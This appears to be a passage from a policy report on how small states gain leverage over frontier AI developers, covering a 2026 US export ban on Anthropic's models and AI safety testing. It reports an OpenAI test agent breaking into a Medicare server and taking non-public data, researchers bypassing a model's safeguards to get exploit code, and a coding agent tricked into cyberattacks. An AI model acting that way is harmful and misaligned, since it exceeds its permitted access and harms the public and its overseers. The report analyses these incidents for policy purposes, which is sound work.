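A small, well-organised country is a convenient place to test a product. Estonia's randomised trial of its learning app, for example, will give OpenAI evidence it could not easily collect in a larger school system. In Singapore, according to RSIS, the Chinese company Alibaba is piloting a set of AI tools and NVIDIA has launched a regional programme for start-ups. Singapore works with both American and Chinese companies, which few places can still do.

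Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, sees a larger role for such countries. Because nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its answers, people rely on tests, audits and certificates to decide whether to trust it. The United States and China cannot easily check each other's systems, so a technically capable country that both trust could do some of this work and gain influence from it. Tran's cases are South Korea, Singapore and India, of which only Singapore is small.

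A test site is valuable to a developer only if people elsewhere care about the results. A Singaporean certificate won't help a developer sell in Europe or America if buyers there ignore it. Other countries also have good schools and digital records, so OpenAI could run its next trial outside Estonia. A state that wants the company to come back has a reason to judge its products leniently, and buyers abroad will know that.

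Language data is a weak offer for a different reason, which is that companies gain little from it when few people speak the language. Microsoft was interested enough in South-East Asian languages to develop MERaLiON, an AI model for the region's speech and languages, with Singapore's research agency A*STAR, but the region has hundreds of millions of people. Icelandic has a few hundred thousand speakers, many of whom also read English, so better Icelandic will add little to a developer's revenue. Iceland gains far more, so it will probably be the one asking for help.

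Developers can already collect much of what is on the open web, but a state can still offer material such as parliamentary recordings, broadcasters' archives and corrected translations. The state cannot effectively take the data back once a developer has a copy, so it should settle what it wants in return before delivering the data, or deliver it in parts.

### A vote in a bloc, and public criticism

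A small member of the European Union can take a complaint about a developer to the European Commission, which acts for a much larger market. After the US order of June 2026, the Commission examined the consequences for European users and said that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026). The Commission also held talks with the US government about restoring access. Estonia or Malta, acting alone, could hardly have counted on the same attention.

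But membership can work against a state that wants something the rest of the bloc does not. Ireland, for example, could not stop the EU from ruling against its tax arrangements with Apple.

Any government can criticise a company in public, and doing so takes almost no resources. Klynge tried this when quiet requests for meetings failed. It works best when the company is worried about its reputation and the criticism gets attention in larger countries. In June, however, Europeans had to aim their criticism at Washington. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, wrote on X that Europe was a reliable partner and no security risk (News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026)). Such statements put little pressure on Anthropic, because it had not chosen to cut off its foreign customers.

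### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how bargaining power shifts from a foreign company to the host government after the company invests. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains the steps. Before a mining company invests, it can choose among several countries, so the host has to offer good terms. Once the company has built a mine, it cannot move it. The government can then raise taxes or add conditions, and the company will usually accept them as long as staying is better than abandoning its investment. The original bargain has become obsolete, and in the extreme case the government seizes the mine.

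The theory fitted the nationalisations of the early 1970s fairly well, but even then some companies protected themselves. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott had allies in Chile and abroad and got nearly full compensation. Anaconda, another American company, had no such allies in Chile and got nothing.

#### Why data centres fit

Like a mine, a data centre is expensive and hard to move. Its owner pays for the building, the cooling and the grid connection before earning anything from it, and the host government can influence its electricity supply and permission to expand. A state that gets little from a developer in the first negotiations may therefore be able to ask for more later.

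A small state can use a data centre to put pressure on an AI developer only if the developer has money at stake in it. In 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate Norway, a 230-megawatt data centre near Narvik. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* praised the area's hydropower, cheap energy and cool climate. OpenAI was to take about half of the capacity, but it never concluded an agreement with the builder, Nscale. In April 2026 Microsoft took over the capacity, as Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported. OpenAI will now rent through Microsoft, according to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*. Norway still gets its data centre, but because the investors are other companies, the site gives it less leverage over OpenAI.

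The host's bargaining power over the owner also weakens as the chips age. Companies can move chips or replace them elsewhere, and *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) warns that rapid changes in chip technology may end a data centre's economic life before its owners have paid off the loans. The building then needs new chips, and the operator can again choose which country to put them in. Eden and colleagues describe a similar pattern in manufacturing, where companies that kept bringing in new technology usually kept their bargaining power.

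A company can also call on its home government. Foreign oil companies defeated a national energy programme in Canada, a larger state, by getting the US government to intervene, moving their rigs abroad and cancelling new investments. American companies also operate many data centres abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 projects outside the United States, using data up to 2024, and estimates that American companies operated 48 percent of them by investment value. The share was 56 percent for projects with a reported AI purpose. These estimates are rough because many projects had no identifiable operator.

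Investment treaties now give companies further protection. Sauvant and Wells (2021) argue in *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain* that governments can no longer count on renegotiating and must get the first contract right. For a data centre, that could mean approving its power supply in stages, each conditional on the state's continued access to the developer's models. Several years after construction begins, the state would still have something the developer wants.

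#### Why software access reverses it

When a ministry buys access to a model, it makes most of the investment that is hard to recover. It connects the model to its databases, trains staff and rewrites its procedures. The developer spends little on that ministry and can sell the capacity to someone else. Bargaining power therefore shifts towards the developer over time.

The formula shows how much this can cost. Suppose a state has a good substitute, with D = 80, and signs at a price of 15. Three years later, changing to that substitute would cost 30, so its value as a fallback has dropped to 50. At renewal the price is:

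(100 − 50 + 10)/2 = 30

A company may double its price at renewal, even though the model is no better and costs no more to run. A state can avoid this by agreeing on the renewal price before it signs the first contract, when it can still walk away, or by keeping a second supplier in use.

Something like this happened with foreign car makers in Mexico, another larger state. The government's position was strongest before the companies entered, because they wanted access to its market. The companies became more powerful once they had built relationships with local suppliers and dealers, and the promise of new technology kept the government interested.

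A state that swaps data-centre sites for model access, as Tiong proposed, loses leverage over the developer as the chips age, while becoming more dependent on the software. The access terms should therefore last at least as long as the state's commitments of land and electricity.

### Could another country attract a frontier developer?

Early in 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Anthropic would be declared a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from Pentagon contracts. Some Europeans suggested that the company move to Europe. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Leicht argues that this was unrealistic.

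The first is computing power. Anthropic was getting about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips through a single American project, while all the public AI computers in the EU's EuroHPC programme had about 57,000 accelerators. The chips differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too large to close in a year or two. The EU's planned gigafactories will not start operating before 2028.

The second is money, because a developer needs the American capital market to pay for its data centres. Leicht also expected Anthropic to avoid anything that might delay the stock-market listing it was planning.

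The third is the US government. If Anthropic became a foreign company, the government could restrict both chip exports to it and its remote use of computers in the United States.

Leicht thinks that even making a public offer would do harm. The US administration knows that Anthropic cannot leave, so an invitation gives the company no extra leverage. Anthropic may have to refuse loudly to show its loyalty.

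Leicht prefers a gradual approach, in which allied democracies persuade American developers to put a sizeable minority of their computing power and business abroad. He argues that countries hosting 10 percent of the world's capacity for running models could raise prices painfully by switching it off, much as oil producers can by cutting supply. A host could also enforce a contract for access by shutting down the data centre if the company stopped serving the country. And it could tax some of the profits if AI replaces workers who now pay income tax, although Leicht concedes that it would have to offer low rates to compete with the United States.

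In return, he suggests that governments offer long-term contracts for public services, fast permits for power plants, training-data rules as liberal as America's, and capital from public funds. He wants a coalition to make the offer, perhaps starting with Canada and Europe, and to keep Washington informed throughout.

No small state could host 10 percent of the world's capacity, so only the coalition would have that leverage. Leicht admits that members without data centres would need some other share of the benefits. His point about contracts applies on a smaller scale, but mainly to commercial disputes, such as a developer wanting to use the host's share of chips for a new training run. If Washington orders the company to stop serving foreigners, switching off the data centre would punish the company for obeying a law it must follow, and the host would also lose the use of those computers.

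#### Austria's proposal

In late June 2026, Austria, which has about nine million people, made the kind of public offer Leicht had warned against. Its government released a letter to Virkkunen in which Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, proposed that the EU explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". According to The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026), Pröll offered the company legal certainty, market access and capital, but did not explain how the plan would work and acknowledged that people would doubt it.

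The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) notes that the letter left open whether Austria wanted a subsidiary, an arrangement for keeping data in Europe, a shareholding or something looser. These would have very different effects:

| Arrangement | What Europe would gain | What the US government could still do |
|---|---|---|
| European subsidiary | Jobs, taxes and a company its courts can reach | Give orders to the American parent |
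| Data stored in Europe | Better protection of users' data | Forbid the parent to offer the model there |
| Shareholding | A share of profits and perhaps some influence | Restrict exports, whoever owns the shares |
| Full relocation | A developer with a European home government | Block the transfer of models and chips, and cut off American data centres |

Only full relocation would change the developer's home government, but it is also what Washington could most easily obstruct. American engineers could move to Vienna, but US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with foreign colleagues as an export. The June order applied to foreign nationals, so a subsidiary's Austrian employees might have lost access to the models along with its customers.

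The US government also takes an interest in much friendlier expansion abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes these sites as potential American strategic assets and argues that who owns them, what workloads they run and which country hosts them all affect US security. A small state that wants to host a developer's most advanced models should therefore expect to negotiate with the US government too, even if the developer is eager to come.

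Anthropic did not immediately reply to a request for comment on Austria's letter, and Virkkunen's office had not responded publicly by 29 June. Austria could not have delivered most of the offer alone, because it does not control access to the EU market. It could have asked Anthropic privately what would make a research office or a modest data centre in Austria worthwhile, and then offered the permits, electricity and government contracts that it does control.

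## Can the developer's home government override the relationship?

The US order that prompted Austria's proposal stopped Anthropic from offering its two best models to anyone for at least two weeks. This is the clearest test so far of how much a relationship with a developer helps a small state when the developer's own government objects.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Ten days earlier, on 2 June, the White House had published an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that seemed to promise light regulation. According to *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, the order provides for a voluntary government review of advanced models, lasting up to 30 days, and expressly creates no licensing requirement.

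According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company put Claude Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June. The same day, it gave selected partners in Project Glasswing Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards.

The Commerce Department's letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not give details of the security concern. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

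A foreign partnership may also have contributed to the ban. *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, from the American foreign policy think tank CFR, reports that some people blame Anthropic for sharing a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission. If they are right, other states' partnerships could carry the same risk.

The department used an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department can send such a letter without publishing a rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence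 services of countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds were open to challenge. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department did not yet have it. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person in every country.

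The order covered Anthropic staff who were neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. A Danish engineer with a green card could keep working on the models, but one on a temporary visa could not. US export rules also count foreign governments and companies as foreign persons, so the order applied to ministries directly.

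American customers lost access too. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models kept running, so a ministry that used the older Claude Opus 4.8 for its correspondence would not have been affected.

Anthropic then sent a co-founder, Tom Brown, to negotiate with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. On 26 June a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos again. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to ‘trusted partners’* (2026) reported that the partners were more than 100 companies and institutions. Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A Singaporean employed by one of them could therefore use Mythos, while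 Singapore's cyber security agency could not.

A third letter, dated 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Foreign members of Project Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos when the letter came, and Anthropic was discussing their access with the government.

Anthropic made concessions to get this result. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company agreed to look for and report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases future models. It also promised government testers early access, staff and significant computing power. A new filter blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests. Foreign customers regained access to a slightly more restrictive product, on terms that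 Anthropic and Washington had settled between themselves.

### What a developer can still promise

Anthropic wanted to keep its foreign customers and called the order a misunderstanding, but it obeyed the same day. Even an envoy on excellent terms with the company could not have prevented it from complying.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that companies and public bodies in friendly states were cut off with no notice and had no claim under their contracts. This is usual when a contract excuses a supplier for obeying the law. One customer with employees in Canada sued the US government rather than Anthropic, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. Such a case may clarify the law for next time, but it is too slow to help during an 18-day ban.

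A small state can still ask for a fallback. Fable already passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8 automatically, and a contract could require the developer to do the same whenever its government forbids the newest model. A hospital's software would then keep working, though less well. The developer can keep this promise as long as the ban leaves some of its models available, as the June ban did.

The June ban also did less harm than a later one might, because Fable had been on sale for only three days and few customers had probably come to depend on it. A ban would do more harm to a tax office that had spent a year building its procedures around one model and never tested them on another.

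### The rules in December 2026

No published US rule now requires a licence before an ordinary customer in a friendly country uses an American model. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that on 19 November the Commerce Department removed its export classification for model weights. That classification came from a January 2025 rule that the Trump administration had declined to enforce. The November rule also tightened controls on chips, including those going to Singapore.

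But the department can reimpose controls by sending another letter. When it lifted those on Fable and Mythos, it reserved the right to do so if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

The voluntary review may matter more from day to day. The administration finalised the framework in early August and kept it secret. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls it voluntary "in name only". RUSI notes that the government gets its preview before any other partner, and that the threshold for including a model is classified. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as unanswered whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A small state that hopes to test a model before its release needs to know this before it spends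 months negotiating with the company.

OpenAI's experience helps explain the critics' doubts about the word "voluntary". On 26 June, at the government's request, it limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited sources who said the government had gone further and was choosing which companies could use new models. A White House official replied that it does not approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be true if companies agree to requests because they fear the consequences of refusing.

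### The security case for control

The US government had better reasons to worry than the weak evidence in Amazon's report. In September 2025, Anthropic detected that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked the company's coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski put the agent's share of the tactical work at 80 to 90 percent, though few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws.

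A home government also has a reason to extend a ban to friendly countries, because a hostile intelligence service can open an account through a company in Tallinn or Singapore and easily evade a ban limited to its own territory. Anyone who gets working attack code out of a model still has it after the developer repairs the safeguard.

Attackers could not download an equally good model. In July the British and American AI safety institutes tested Kimi K3, a new open-weight model from Moonshot AI, on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code they like. The best closed models reached it on an average of 20 flaws. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the figures show roughly what an attacker would gain by bypassing those safeguards completely.

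In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the conservative American think tank Hudson Institute, Fried sets out the US government's view that frontier models are strategic assets, like advanced chips, and that limiting their spread is part of a government's duty. American voters can remove a government that uses this power badly, but they have no say over Anthropic's management. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a law with a fair and transparent procedure.

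The order itself is harder to defend, partly because it treated Estonia the same as Russia. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, but it says the Commerce Department's own testing centre found Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

A small state can accept the security argument and still object to how Washington applied it. It could ask for reasons, some notice, and an exemption for its hospitals and cyber defenders. American officials are more likely to agree to these requests than to give up the power.

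### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained the source of this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They begin by observing that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs. Banks joined SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages about international payments, largely because other banks already used it.

A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks after the EU ordered it to and the US Congress threatened sanctions. Besides authority over the hub, a state needs laws and agencies that let it give such orders. The June letter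 was an attempt to use old export laws to give such orders for AI models.

The theory applies to three layers of AI:

| Layer | Where it is concentrated | How Washington can shut others out | How it can watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Three American developers, with Chinese ones some months behind | Order a developer to stop serving foreigners | Obtain a developer's records of who uses a model and for what |
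| Chips | American designers, above all NVIDIA | Refuse export licences, even for many chips that factories abroad produce | Ask who will use the chips before granting a licence |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Forbid them to offer a model or rent out computing power | Demand data they hold, including data on servers abroad |

The layers differ in how fast a ban takes effect. A state that has bought chips can go on using them after Washington stops further sales, so the effect is spread over several years. But it can lose access to a model on a developer's servers overnight. Hosting the model in-country doesn't prevent this if the developer still controls the licence. Fried reports that the French government's advisory council on AI called the June ban "the materialization of the kill switch".

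China also has chokepoints. According to *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026), it used its near-monopolies in critical minerals to retaliate during the tariff war with the United States. It has less leverage over countries that download Chinese models, because it cannot switch off a copy on someone else's machine, but it could still stop its companies from publishing the next version.

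Using a chokepoint also gives other countries a reason to avoid depending on it. War on the Rocks, an American site on defence policy, warns that every unpredictable pause in US access may push companies and governments towards Chinese models that are nearly as good and cheaper. This limits how often Washington can use its power without losing some of it. But governments can't end their dependence quickly, because the United States and China together control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI, by Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate.

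### Export promotion and Pax Silica

The US government also wants other countries to buy American AI. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program. Under the program, groups of US companies offer packages of chips, data centres, models and applications, and federal agencies can help with loans and guarantees. The Commerce Department's aims can therefore conflict. In November, its export control bureau, BIS (2026), committed to promoting American technology worldwide while keeping sensitive technology from people who might use it against the United States.

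The two aims conflicted in June. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reports that US officials announced new initiatives to expand Pax Silica on June 25, while the ban was still in force. The United States started this group in 2025 to secure supplies of AI models, chips and critical minerals. By August about two dozen countries had joined, including Japan, Australia and South Korea. Members get access to shared investment opportunities, and the group encourages them to coordinate their export controls. Its declaration is not binding, and membership gave no protection in June because the order covered foreign persons from every country.

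In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to 35 countries that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement, a looser American declaration. Without naming China, the draft says they cannot belong to both the American and the Chinese frameworks for AI: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Xi Jinping had launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July, and Kazakhstan had joined both sides. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a US official who found it difficult to see how a country could join both and remain a trusted partner.

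The draft had no date, and Reuters could not establish when the department would send it or whether the text would change. It still shows that Washington may want more from customers than money. A small state that trades heavily with China could harm its relations with Beijing by keeping good standing in the American system, and it would have to weigh that risk against benefits that Pax Silica does not guarantee.

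On the other hand, the export drive gives small states an argument in Washington. If US officials want a country to build its public services on American models, that country's diplomats can ask for assurances that the models will stay available. They can point out that the events of June made Chinese models look safer to some buyers. No single small market is large enough to make this argument decisive, but it appeals to the administration's existing wish to export American models.

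### Two channels

A small state therefore needs one channel to the company and another to the company's home government. The second is often easier to set up, because most small states already have an embassy in Washington. Finding the right officials is harder. Lutnick signed the June letters, but BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the November rule on chips. Anthropic worked on the executive order with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, two White House offices and several security agencies. An embassy that deals mainly with the State Department could miss most of the people who decide.

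The embassy should also have its request ready before a crisis. The permission of 26 June went to particular organisations rather than to countries, so a small state could list the perhaps ten bodies that would most need a restricted model, such as the grid operator, the central bank and the national cyber security team. The list could record who would control access at each body and how they would prevent leaks. The state could then give the same list to the developer and the Commerce Department.

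An envoy in San Francisco probably could not have warned ministers of the June order, since Anthropic's public account suggests that the letter surprised the company. An embassy in Washington might not have known in advance either, but it could have seen months earlier that Anthropic and the administration were at odds, and advised ministries to keep a second supplier.

### The company as ally and as liability

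In June, Anthropic was a useful ally to foreign customers because it too needed Fable back on sale, having filed confidentially for a stock-market listing. Its engineers could answer the technical complaint, and Wingrove and Metz report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026) that Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials. Few small states could have got that much attention in two weeks. Foreign customers got Fable back on the same day as Americans.

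Anthropic's interests diverged from those of foreign organisations over Mythos. The company accepted a permission that served American organisations first, and it had little reason to refuse for the sake of foreign ones. A state that depends on a restricted model should therefore expect less help from the company's lobbying than a state that buys products on general sale.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon could make the company a liability for small states that work with it. In 2025 the Pentagon agreed not to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Early in 2026 it asked to use Claude for any lawful military purpose, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation in September,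 according to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

Fried explains that a military may see a supplier as a weakness if that supplier reserves the right to suspend service in a crisis. After June, small states could see their reliance on American AI in much the same way.

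The dispute can also harm Anthropic's foreign partners. The designation required defence contractors to certify that they were not using Claude in their Pentagon work, which could affect a small state's own arms or software companies. A government that publicly takes Anthropic's side may annoy the officials whose approval it needs. Contacts at the company can also become less useful. Amodei, the chief executive, took a hands-off role during the June talks to reduce friction, so a foreign minister who had spent years getting to know him would have needed a different contact that month.

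Choosing a developer on better terms with the White House would not necessarily protect a small state from restrictions. OpenAI had no feud comparable to Anthropic's, yet it also had to limit its next model. OpenAI received a request before its launch, so no customer lost a service they were already using, whereas Anthropic received an order three days after its launch. Anthropic's poor relations with the White House may explain part of the difference, but OpenAI had also just seen what happened to Anthropic and had good reason to consult the government first.

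Political favour can change quickly. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the settlement as "a fragile truce". A small state is safer asking Washington, in its own name, for continued access for particular public services, whichever American model they use. It then doesn't have to take a position on Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, and the request still makes sense if the state changes supplier.

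## Can a small state gain knowledge of, or influence over, AI safety?

Besides access, a state may want a developer to give it early warning of what new models can do, the right to test a model, or prompt notice when one causes harm, or it may want the company to change its behavior. Official announcements tend to call all of these "cooperation", but a company can grant one and refuse the rest.

### Early warning

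Most small states learned about Claude Mythos Preview from Anthropic's public statement of 7 April. The statement was still useful. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Singapore's cyber security agency urged companies to install the fixes for all serious software flaws and to require more than a password at login. With a month's notice, the agency could have given this advice before attackers heard the news.

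Developers promise a few larger states more than this. Anthropic (2026) says it will share its findings on new abilities and risks with Australia's AI Safety Institute and take part in joint evaluations, as it already does with institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan. That commitment is firmer than its memorandum of understanding with Australia, which mentions only "technical exchanges". OpenAI's arrangement with Britain is vaguer. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is voluntary and says the partnership "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information.

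A small state may be able to get some information about AI safety from another government. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes an agreement between Australia and Britain to share what their institutes know about emerging AI abilities and how to test for them. A small state that wanted a similar agreement would have to persuade the British government instead of a company. It might learn less than it hoped, because an institute that tests unreleased models usually has to keep some findings confidential.

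### Technical skill and the right to test

Britain's AI Security Institute could test Mythos Preview itself, while Singapore's government had to rely on what the institute and Anthropic chose to publish. Published evaluations are free, and they may be enough for a minister who wants to know roughly how dangerous a model is. But a government that relies on them cannot ask for another test or find out how the model would behave in its own hospitals.

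Technical skill helps a state get access because developers benefit from good testers. Anthropic says its arrangements with safety institutes have helped developers make their models safer. If testers find a flaw in the safeguards before release, the company avoids learning about it later in public. A team that can't find such flaws takes up engineers' time, and every extra tester is another place from which a dangerous model could leak.

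A government also needs skilled people to understand what a developer tells it. Singapore's digital minister said in May that if public institutions don't know enough to ask the right questions, "we are sunk", because they cannot judge whether the risks they are taking are acceptable (Teo, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*).

Skill in testing only partly explains which governments AI companies work with. On 1 April Anthropic promised Australia joint evaluations, although the Australian government was still setting up its institute in late May. Australia's energy, land and alliance with the United States probably mattered more than its testers did. Even if a small state builds an excellent institute, the US government may object to its testing unreleased models.

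Singapore has tried going through a distributor of frontier models. On 12 June its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) signed an MOU with Microsoft to develop ways of testing models, including how safely they work in different languages. Lee reports that IMDA acknowledged Microsoft is not a leading frontier developer like Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, but pointed out that its cloud service offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This may help with models that are already on sale, but Microsoft can hardly let Singapore test an unreleased Claude model without Anthropic's consent.

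### What a small institute can contribute

Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons or advanced cyber attacks requires scarce specialists and a lot of computing power. A small institute will do better with questions that larger ones have little reason to study, such as whether a model's safeguards work in the national language.

Singapore's AI safety institute led a joint testing exercise in 2025 with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Malay, Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The partners translated more than 6,000 prompts, which covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Another AI model judged the answers, and human speakers of each language checked them.

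The strength of the safeguards varied by language, and the pattern depended on the type of harm. The AI judge's reliability also varied by language. A developer that tests its safeguards in English, or uses an AI to judge the results in Telugu, may therefore miss failures that native speakers would notice, and even a very small country can supply native speakers.

The partners didn't need anyone's permission because both models were open-weight. An institute can run similar tests on a closed model through an ordinary paid account, but only after release and if the developer's terms allow it. By publishing good results, the institute can show the developer what it would add as an early tester. The developer has no duty to fix problems the institute finds.

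Singapore is also launching a scheme to accredit private companies that test AI, so that businesses know which testers to trust. This costs a government much less than doing all the tests itself. But an accredited tester, like a government one, can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

### The Medicare breach

Among larger states, Australia, with about 27 million people, has the most relevant experience of how companies notify governments of AI incidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and the company told the government almost three months later.

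OpenAI was evaluating an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what the agent did, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to make the server of Medicare's statistics service carry out its instructions, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

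The table combines Information Age's timeline with details from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on reports in the Guardian and elsewhere.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare statistics service |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past test and training runs |
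| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible, keeps for tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells Australia's signals intelligence agency |
| Nine days after the email | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute have been informed |
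| 22 September | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive apologises at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |

For the first eight weeks, even OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, and for the next four it knew but did not tell Australia. A duty to give notice could have shortened only those four weeks. The earlier delay was a failure of monitoring, which a foreign government has no way to correct. OpenAI has said it wanted to finish its investigation and give a full account, but should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

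Contact at the highest level did not help. Bot Mutiny relays a report that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and that Marles said Altman had not mentioned the breach. Australia then lost more time through its own procedures. A small state can easily avoid this delay by giving every major developer a contact who answers at night and knows which minister to call.

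#### What Australia had agreed with OpenAI

Australia had less of an agreement with OpenAI than with two of its competitors. The federal government's MOU with Anthropic was the first under its National AI Plan, and GovTech Review's *Federal government signs AI MOU with Microsoft* (2026) describes Microsoft's, announced in late April, as the second. OpenAI's known dealings in the country were of other kinds:

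- a small contract with the Treasury, which SmartCompany's *Neural Notes* (2026) says observers saw as a foothold for larger government deals
- an MOU with a private company, NEXTDC, for a data centre in Sydney, where OpenAI intends to be one of the first customers
- an MOU with the state of South Australia, which its premier signed at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco (Godde, in *Premier pens deal with ChatGPT developer on US trip*)

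There is no sign that any of these required OpenAI to report a breach to the federal government. An MOU like Anthropic's would not have helped either, because it has no clause on incidents. A state that wants prompt notice has to ask for it explicitly, with a deadline, a named recipient and a definition of "incident" broad enough to include a company's internal tests. Australia had not bought the agent involved in this case, so a clause limited to contracted services would not have covered it.

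#### What changed afterwards

*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (Pearlman, 2026) describes the company's new commitments. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the hearing that OpenAI would notify the relevant parties of a breach immediately and keep them updated. The company is checking its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches, and will add monitoring when it trains new models. Kwon said OpenAI would also support laws requiring companies to report breaches. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same inquiry that Anthropic would have given notice "within a matter of days or sooner".

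The Australian government set up a task force and ordered a rapid review. According to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026), laws planned for 2027 may require AI companies to report breaches. Until then, Australia is relying on OpenAI to do what Kwon said it would.

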